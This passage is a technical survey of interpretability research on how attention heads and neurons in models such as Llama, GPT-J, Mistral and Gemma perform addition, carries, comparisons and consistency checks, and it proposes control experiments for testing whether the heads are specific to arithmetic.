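The evidence for heuristics comes from Llama-3-8B. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each later layer are enough for the circuit to work well. Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of rule, such as "the result is in this range" or "the first operand is even", and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one. When they zeroed all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on prompts that the rule covers, and generally fell less on other prompts. The remaining rules presumably still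 produced the right answer in most cases.

The evidence for the clock is strongest in GPT-J. About 1% of its neurons are enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly, and the inputs to these neurons are periodic in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs with fitted periodic functions, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. They suggest that a model might use circles because the linear part of its number representation is too imprecise. In GPT-J, adding along the linear part would get fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for the model.

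GPT-J's mistakes fit the clock but don't rule out heuristics. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. Failed carries don't seem to be the cause, because answers that are 10 too low are no more common when the last digits produce a carry. A model would make this kind of mistake if it read the last digit from a circle and the rough size from somewhere less precise, or if it had good rules for last digits and poor rules for ranges.

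The two accounts partly overlap. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that responds when an operand leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. They count this as a heuristic, but it could equally be a reading from the circle with period 5. The accounts differ on whether such neurons work together to add angles, which requires multiplying values from the two operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they couldn't isolate that step in GPT-J. They also found that the sum's helix explains less in Llama-3.1-8B, which they think likely uses a modified method, perhaps because of its gated MLPs.

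Feucht and colleagues' work on months has since strengthened the case that Llama-3.1-8B uses something like a clock, because each of their 28 neurons follows one period and writes to the matching circle. But those neurons are all in one layer, and the model may use both methods. Which method it uses matters little for classifying heads, because the MLPs need the same operands either way.

### Heads that control the carry

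Attention heads may have more to do in models that split numbers into digits, because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts many columns away, as in Quirke and colleagues' small addition models. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies such sums in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. In 35556 + 24447 = 60003, the last column produces a carry, and the three columns to its left each total 9, so they pass it on. This is a carry chain of length 4. If the second number is 24442 instead, those three columns still total 9 but receive no carry, and the answer is 59998.

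To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues ran a sum without a carry. At the digit that decides the carry, they replaced one head's value vector with the one from a matching sum that has a carry. In Mistral-7B, replacing the strongest head's vector raised the probability of the carried first digit by 52 percentage points for chains of length 1, but by only about 2 points for chains of length 2.

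For the shortest chains, the two strongest heads in Mistral-7B are L20H30 and L17H25. As the model writes each digit of the answer, they attend to the next column of both numbers. Wang and colleagues then set the two strongest heads' attention to those digits to zero in each model. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layer:

| Accuracy, chains of length 1 | Intact | Two carry heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
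|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

The wrong answers show more clearly than the fall in accuracy that these heads control whether the model carries. In each model, about 98% or more of the wrong answers left out the carry, so 44 + 28 would come out as 62 instead of 72. A general breakdown would have produced many kinds of errors.

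The heads probably don't compute the carry, though. Swapping the outputs of early MLPs also changed the answer, but this effect almost vanished when Wang and colleagues held the two strongest heads at their original values. The MLPs seem to prepare information at the digits' own positions, and the heads then deliver it. Wang and colleagues describe the heads as transmitting values that encode the carry. The model could compute at the position of the 8, which comes after the 4, whether 4 + 8 produces a carry, or a later MLP could compute this after the heads have brought over both digits.

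The paper reports that Mistral-7B's accuracy on 20-digit sums rose from 2.98% (2% in the abstract) to 38.21% without any training, but the researchers' program did the difficult part, which was working out the carries. Before the model wrote each digit, the program checked the remaining columns to see whether a carry would arrive. If so, it increased the carry heads' attention to the column where the carry starts. If not, it set their attention to the next column to zero.

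The model therefore received the answer to every carry question through its attention weights. This is strong evidence that the heads can control the output, but it doesn't show whether they can find a carry themselves. On 60-digit sums, the intervention raised accuracy only from zero to 0.22%. In a separate test on chains of length 10, increasing the attention weights raised Mistral-7B's accuracy only from 17.9% to 19.2%. Wang and colleagues think that the value vectors themselves lose information about the carry as chains get longer. Many of the remaining errors on long numbers come from adding digits in the wrong columns, which the intervention doesn't address.

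Fine-tuning produced a better candidate for a head that does arithmetic. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on a mixture that included many long carry chains, and two new kinds of head appeared. A "detection head" carries information about each digit of the first number to the matching digit of the second. A "target head" then attends to the digit where the carry starts. In 233331 + 366671 = 600002, it attends to the 7, because 3 + 7 produces the carry and is the first column after those that sum to 9.

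| Accuracy, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 4 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| Detection head ablated | 100% | 100% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Target head ablated | 100% | 100% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Random ablation | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 90.5% |

Without either head, the model did about as well on long chains as it would by guessing whether a carry arrives. Removing the detection head also disrupted the target head's attention, which suggests the two work in sequence.

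The target head has to skip every column that totals 9 and stop at the first one that doesn't. Its attention weights therefore depend on the results of several small additions, so choosing where to attend is part of the calculation, even if the head then copies only information about a digit. Wang and colleagues call their account of the detection head a guess, and they don't show which component compares each column's total with 9. Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B developed similar heads, but the original models showed no such strategy.

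### Heads that work out what to add

A single head can add a fixed number, because its output-value matrices can apply the same rotation to any number it reads. The "successor heads" that Gould and colleagues reported in 2023 always perform the same computation. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes them as helping a model predict the next item in an order, such as "3" after "2".

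When the number to add changes from prompt to prompt, a model must infer it from the examples. If 5 goes with 8 and 1 goes with 4, for instance, the model should infer that the number is 3 and match 10 with 13. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-instruct this kind of task in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*. They reduced the mechanism to three heads and six dimensions of each head's output. Four of the dimensions track the last digit with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the other two track the size of the number.

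The heads combine evidence about $k$ from all the examples. Attention suits this because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. If the position of each example's output holds an estimate of $k$, the head can average the estimates. Averaging is a different calculation from subtracting 5 from 8 to get an estimate. Since the 8 comes after the 5, earlier components could do the subtraction at the position of the 8, and the head would only have to collect the result.

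Hu and colleagues also found that later examples suppress mistakes the model picked up from earlier ones. Averaging independent estimates would dilute a mistake but wouldn't correct it. The signal from a later example must therefore depend partly on the earlier ones, which suggests that some of the computation happens before these three heads combine the signals.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a stranger task, in which every sum in the examples is one too high, as in "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". The model has to add the numbers and then add one more. With four examples in the prompt, path patching in Llama-3-8B identified 15 heads in three groups:

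| Group | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 5 | 21 to 24 |
| Function induction | 3 | 23 and 26 |
| Consolidation | 7 | 28 to 31 |

The names follow those of induction heads, but here the model repeats the extra step of adding one rather than a sequence of tokens. The function induction heads are L23H13, L23H15 and L26H2. In Mistral-7B, the same three groups are all in the last three layers, and the two consolidation heads there have a weaker effect.

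All 15 of the Llama heads come after the point where Yan could switch off attention without affecting ordinary addition. That point therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a test using only bare sums would make these heads look irrelevant to arithmetic. Their late position is also consistent with the model first producing the ordinary sum and then adjusting it.

Path patching shows which heads pass on the effect of the examples, but not which component first compares the 3 in "1+1=3" with the expected 2. To test whether a head makes this comparison, a researcher could probe the examples' positions just before the head reads them. If the extra 1 is already decodable there, the head may only be copying it. If it is decodable only from the head's output, and patching that output changes how much the model adds, there is much stronger evidence that the head computes it.

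## Testing arithmetic heads on other tasks

Nikankin and colleagues tested L16H21 only on arithmetic, so Llama-3-8B might also need this head to repeat a number, compare two numbers or pick out the first word in a list. Each task shares some properties with "226 − 68 =" and lacks others, so removing the head during each one would show which properties its effect depends on.

### Choosing the control tasks

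Five controls cover most of the ways an operand-moving head could be more general than it looks. A model without instruction training would usually need a few worked examples before each prompt.

| Control | Example and answer | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a number | "First of 226 and 68:" 226 | The numbers | The calculation |
| Comparing two numbers | "Is 226 > 68?" Yes | The numbers and the need to combine them | The numerical answer |
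| Continuing a sequence | "222, 224, 226," 228 | The numbers and a numerical answer | The operator and the stated second operand |
| Retrieving a word | "First of lamp and river:" lamp | The position and the retrieval | The numbers |
| Arithmetic in words | "Nine minus four is" five | The calculation | The digits |

The next table lists the expected results for four kinds of operand-moving head. "Yes" means that removing the head should hurt performance on the task, unless another head compensates.

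| What the head fetches | Number copying | Comparison | Sequence | Word retrieval | Arithmetic in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any item the prompt calls for | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers, for any purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Numbers, only for calculation | No | Perhaps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Numbers in digits, only for calculation | No | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |

Only the heads in the bottom two rows are arithmetic-specific. Number copying is the control that best separates them from the other heads. Comparison is harder to interpret because a model could compare 226 with 68 by subtracting.

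Removing a head may leave copying unaffected because other components compensate, so inserting the head's output from one task into another would be more informative. Suppose we record L16H21's output on "First of 300 and 68:" and insert it into a run on "226 − 68 =". If the answer moves from 158 towards 232 (300 − 68), the head also carries the first number in copying prompts, whether or not the model needs that head to copy.

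### A head for both copying and addition in Gemma 4 31B

*Borrowed Geometry*, Abay Bektursun's study of Gemma 4 31B, contains the most direct published comparison between copying and addition. Removing L27H28 hurt performance more than removing any of the other 191 heads in layers 24 to 29, both on adding binary numbers and on copying strings of bits.

Bektursun took six of Gemma's 60 layers out of the language model, froze their weights, and attached a trainable linear encoder and decoder. The encoder turned the input bits into vectors for the frozen layers to process, and the decoder turned the result back into bits. The encoder and decoder had between about 113,000 and 500,000 parameters, depending on the version, while the frozen layers had about 2.9 billion.

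Bektursun then zeroed one head at a time and measured the share of wrong bits at length 30, where guessing gives 0.50. Zeroing L27H28 raised this error by 0.244 on copying and 0.215 on addition. The head also attends to matching tokens in English. Across 95 sentences, its attention to tokens that match the current one was 2.6 times the average for these layers, ranking it 19th of the 192 heads.

This combination suggests that L27H28 is a general copying head that addition also relies on. However, the English score measures only where the head attends, not whether it copies. The ablations also can't show which task needs the head more, because removing it seems to have brought both close to guessing, given that the intact system got about 22% of the bits wrong on copying and 27% on addition in related tests.

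A swap test casts more doubt on the copying explanation. Bektursun replaced L27H28's output with its output on a different input. Accuracy stayed at 78% on copying and went from 73% to 72% on addition, and the model's answers on both tasks did not move towards the answers for the other input. If the head had been carrying the bits, the swap should have changed the answers. The head may instead supply something that is the same for every input, such as information about position. Zeroing it may also have put the later layers into an unusual state.

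The choice of head may also depend on the training run. Bektursun warns that newly trained versions can rely on different heads. Removing any one of 70 heads raised the error on addition by more than 0.05. Gemma's frozen weights do contribute something, since its layers had an error of 0.21 on addition, compared with 0.38 for a frozen transformer with random weights. But a small LSTM trained from scratch did slightly better than Gemma's layers, with an error of 0.195. The study is therefore evidence about what Gemma's heads can do inside a new system, but only weak evidence about how Gemma answers "226 − 68 =" in text.

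### Heads for particular operations

There is stronger evidence that some heads matter more for one operation than for another. In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Zeping Yu and Sophia Ananiadou zeroed each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-7B, Meta's original model of that size. They measured accuracy on 1,600 two-digit problems, some written in digits and some in words. Removing most heads cost less than 2 points, and only three heads cost 10 points or more:

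| Accuracy | Intact | Without L17H22 | Without L15H9 | Without L14H19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 74.8% | 53.4% | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| Addition | 96.8% | 42.9% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| Subtraction | 94.4% | 72.3% | 84.6% | 93.2% |
| Multiplication | 56.6% | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| Division | 51.4% | 48.2% | 29.5% | 13.8% |

L17H22 and L14H19 form a double dissociation. Removing L17H22 lowered the score by 53.9 points on addition and 3.2 on division, while removing L14H19 lowered it by 4.3 on addition and 37.6 on division. GPT-J has a similar pair. Removing L13H9 lowered subtraction from 78.6% to 41.8% but division only from 51.5% to 50.0%. Removing L14H14 lowered division to 34.4% and left subtraction at 80.0%.

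Yu and Ananiadou did not test these heads on tasks without arithmetic. L17H22 matters more for addition and subtraction than for division, but it could also be essential for copying numbers or for some kinds of ordinary text.

#### What L17H22 might contribute

Removing L17H22 lowered accuracy on one-, two- and three-digit additions by similar proportions (46.5%, 58.4% and 52.5%). The loss was also similar for digits that depend on a carry (57.1%) and digits that don't (59.2%). Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the head stores what the model has memorized about one-digit sums, but a head that moves operands would produce the same pattern, because a model that never receives one of its operands should fail at long and short sums alike, with or without a carry.

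Their main method, comparative neuron analysis, traces how the head affects the answer. For each MLP neuron, they calculate how much it raises the log-probability of the predicted token $w$:

$$I_n = \log p(w \mid s + m_n v_n) - \log p(w \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the residual stream before the MLP's output, $m_n$ is the neuron's activity and $v_n$ is the vector it writes. They compute $I_n$ with and without the head to find the neurons where it changes most. On "3+5=", the largest change was in neuron 3696 of layer 28, which promotes tokens such as "8", "eight" and "VIII". Zeroing L17H22 reduced this neuron's activity from 6.21 to 0.95 and its importance from 0.82 to 0.13.

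For each one-digit addition or subtraction, they then kept only the 99 neurons with the largest changes and zeroed the others in layers 17 to 31. Accuracy fell by just 3.9%. L17H22 seems to act through a small number of later neurons, as we'd expect from a head that moves operands. The analysis doesn't show whether the head delivers the 3, the 5 or a partly finished 8. Swapping in its output from a sum with one operand changed would help to distinguish these possibilities.

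#### Expressions with two operations

In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for similar differences in expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2). They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used attribution patching and integrated gradients to estimate how important each connection was. The top 1% of connections recovered an average of 85% of the model's performance.

They split the important heads into early heads, which move information within the expression, and late heads, which bring it to the last position. For each pair of expression types, they measured the overlap between the two sets of heads as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was high when the expressions shared a type of operation, with one cluster for addition and subtraction, another for multiplication and a third for division. This fits the Llama-7B results and Zhang and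 colleagues' finding that addition and subtraction have almost the same key heads in Llama-2.

The overlaps are weaker evidence than Llama-7B's accuracy figures because they depend on a cutoff applied to estimated effects. A head just above the cutoff for one expression type and just below it for another counts as a difference, even if its effect is nearly the same in both. Comparing two separate samples of the same type would show how much of the difference is noise. Like the Llama-7B study, this one compares kinds of arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether the heads are specific to arithmetic as a whole.

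### Heads for counting, comparing and checking

Successor heads advance days and months as well as numbers, so someone who tested such a head only on "226 + 1 =" and number copying might wrongly conclude that it is specific to adding numbers. Whether this makes the head less arithmetic-specific depends on whether advancing a day or month counts as arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B uses some of the same MLP neurons for months and for ordinary sums, so a question about months isn't a good non-arithmetic control.

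#### Number sequences

In a harder sequence task, the model has to find the number to add. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, gave the model sequences of 29 different numbers in which the differences between consecutive numbers repeat. A sequence might rise by 7, rise by 6 and fall by 8, then make the same three changes much later from a different starting number. To predict the last of these changes, the model has to find the earlier −8 and add it to the current number.

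They patched activations from such a sequence into a run on a sequence consisting only of 100s. From about layer 15, this raised the probability of 100 plus the stored difference. The model can evidently retrieve a difference from one place and add it to a number from another. Probes could also decode the difference at the position where it first occurred, so the heads may only need to retrieve the difference, not compute it.

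Chowdhury and colleagues patched every head separately, but they combined the results into scores for token positions and didn't identify which heads were responsible. The retrieval happens at roughly the depth where L15H13 and L16H21 fetch operands for ordinary sums, so the two tasks plausibly share heads, but the similar depth doesn't establish that they do.

The results also come only from sequences that the model continued correctly. Its average error over the full set was 4.27, which is poor. Consecutive numbers differ by 1 to 9 in either direction, so repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5. The reported $R^2$ of 0.996 is also less impressive than it looks, because the next number is always within 9 of the last one.

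#### Comparisons

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, used questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and patched activations between each question and its counterpart with the two numbers swapped. In Qwen2.5-3B, heads L24H5 and L24H7 had the largest effects. The main direction of variation in each head's output separated "yes" prompts from "no" prompts, and adding or subtracting that direction often reversed the model's answer.

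The two leading directions of variation in the residual stream entering layer 24 showed no such separation, so Bhardia and colleagues infer that these heads help to create the "greater than" signal. This inference isn't secure, because a signal can be present in a direction that varies less, and the heads could also copy a finished comparison from the second number's position. The direction might also represent "yes" in general. Testing the heads on questions such as "Is a whale a mammal?" would check this last possibility.

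In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same search identified L15H4 as a candidate, which is not one of the three heads that all four operators share. But reversing the numbers is a poor test for heads that move operands. Suppose one head carries the first number. If we patch only that head from "Is 1987 > 1923?" into "Is 1923 > 1987?", the model receives 1987 twice, so the patch can't fully restore the original answer. L16H21 and L15H13 could therefore deliver numbers for comparisons and still rank below L15H4. Bhardia and colleagues found that outside the Qwen family, the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over more components.

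#### Checking a written sum

Consistency heads are an example of how a head can matter in arithmetic text without calculating anything. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to classify worked solutions to short word problems as valid or invalid. A solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 and then conclude that Jane has 13 apples.

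In Qwen2.5-1.5B, L12H2 attends strongly from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the written result when the two match. The first digits always match because every result and error in the dataset lies between 10 and 19. Attention between the second digits is strong only when they match. The head behaves the same way for a correct solution as for an incorrect one that gives 16 as both the written result and the final answer, so it responds to whether the two numbers match rather than whether the sum is right.

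This explains why a repeated error can be harder for the models to detect than a single one. The researchers scored the models on pairs of one correct and one faulty solution. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 60% of pairs right when only one number was wrong, but only 12% when the same wrong number appeared twice, although all four models could give the right sum themselves. The researchers then took the outputs of six consistency heads from prompts where the two numbers disagreed and inserted them into runs on repeated errors. They compared the results with those for six other heads chosen at random, and conclude that a few consistency heads can control the model's verdict.

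The calculation seems to happen too late for the check to use it. Probes could decode the correct sum only from the higher layers, while the consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied information from layer 22 back into layer 1, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%. They studied only additions of two single-digit numbers and didn't test the heads on matching words, so the heads might compare any two items, not just numbers.

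### Searching for specific heads across many abilities

The studies of counting, comparing and checking each start from one task. Bair and colleagues use compressed sensing to look for the heads behind several abilities, then test each group of heads on the other abilities. They remove many random groups of heads and estimate each head's effect from the results. This takes up to 50 times fewer evaluations than choosing heads greedily, which requires testing every head again after each choice. Choosing five heads greedily in a model with 1,024 would take about 5,120 evaluations.

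If $y$ lists the model's accuracy in $M$ evaluations, and $\Phi$ is a table with a 1 wherever an evaluation removed a given head, the estimated effects are

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

where $\beta_0$ is the intact model's accuracy. The first term makes the estimates fit the measured accuracies. The second, whose strength is $\lambda$, pushes most of the estimates to zero, since the method assumes that only a few heads matter. The heads with the most negative values are the candidates.

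The method also assumes that the effects of removing heads roughly add up, which is false for heads that can replace each other. Suppose that removing head A or head B alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 20 points. If each evaluation removes each head with probability 0.1, removing A lowers the score by only 2 points on average, because B is usually still there. The search would detect the pair more easily than single ablation would, but it would still greatly underestimate the pair's importance.

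Bair and colleagues used broader controls than most studies of arithmetic. They chose the maths heads using 100 problems from GSM8K, then tested the effect of removing them on the full set and on a separate set of arithmetic problems. Performance fell sharply on both, so the effect isn't specific to the wording of GSM8K. They also measured code generation, rhyming, swearing and general benchmarks, in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Across the abilities they studied, removing as few as five heads lowered performance on the target task by up to 60% while largely preserving performance on unrelated tasks.

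This is good evidence that some heads matter far more for mathematics than for most other tasks, and Zhang and colleagues' humanities control in Llama-2 supports this. Neither study shows that these heads do the mathematics alone. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.

#### Comparing how specialized models changed

Another approach compares models after specialized training. Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, started from versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained separately on maths, code, following instructions and recalling knowledge. Their aim was to merge these into one model, so they needed to know which weight changes mattered for each ability. They scored the change in each weight as

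$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,H_{ii}\,(w_i^{*} - w_i^{0})^2$$

Here $w_i^{0}$ and $w_i^{*}$ are the weight before and after training, and $H_{ii}$ estimates how sharply the loss curves as that weight moves. For example, a change of 0.02 with a curvature of 50 scores 0.010, while a larger change of 0.05 with a curvature of 2 scores 0.0025. They kept the high-scoring changes and reset the other weights to their original values.

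Mahdavinia and colleagues report that the retained changes form specialized heads in the output matrices of late layers. They also report that curvature is very similar across the specialized models, so weights that are sensitive for maths tend to be sensitive for other abilities too. For comparison, models trained on the same data with different learning-rate schedules had almost identical curvature.

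Weight changes are weaker evidence of specificity than ablations. They show where training altered the model, but a head that already fetched operands well might hardly change. Training may also give a head a function it didn't have before, as may also be true of the 32 heads that Zhang and colleagues trained. Researchers could test for arithmetic heads by removing the heads that changed only in the maths model and measuring the damage to sums and to number copying, in both the original model and the trained one.

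### Comparisons missing for the best-known heads

None of the studies that identified L16H21, L15H13 and L2H2 as important for arithmetic in Llama-3 models reports how removing these heads affects number copying, number comparison or word retrieval. The same results are missing for GPT-J's 11 operand-moving heads, L12H22 and L13H11 in Llama-2, and L17H22 in Llama-7B.

Arithmetic written in words has received more attention, but the published figures don't include separate results for these heads on such problems. Yu and Ananiadou averaged over problems in digits and in words, and Kisako and colleagues compared whole circuits.

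The missing experiment would be fairly small. A researcher could remove L16H21, L15H13, L2H2 and 100 random heads from nearby layers, one at a time, and test each removal on 200 prompts for each of the five controls. This would take about 103,000 short runs, roughly as many as removing each of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads on 100 prompts.
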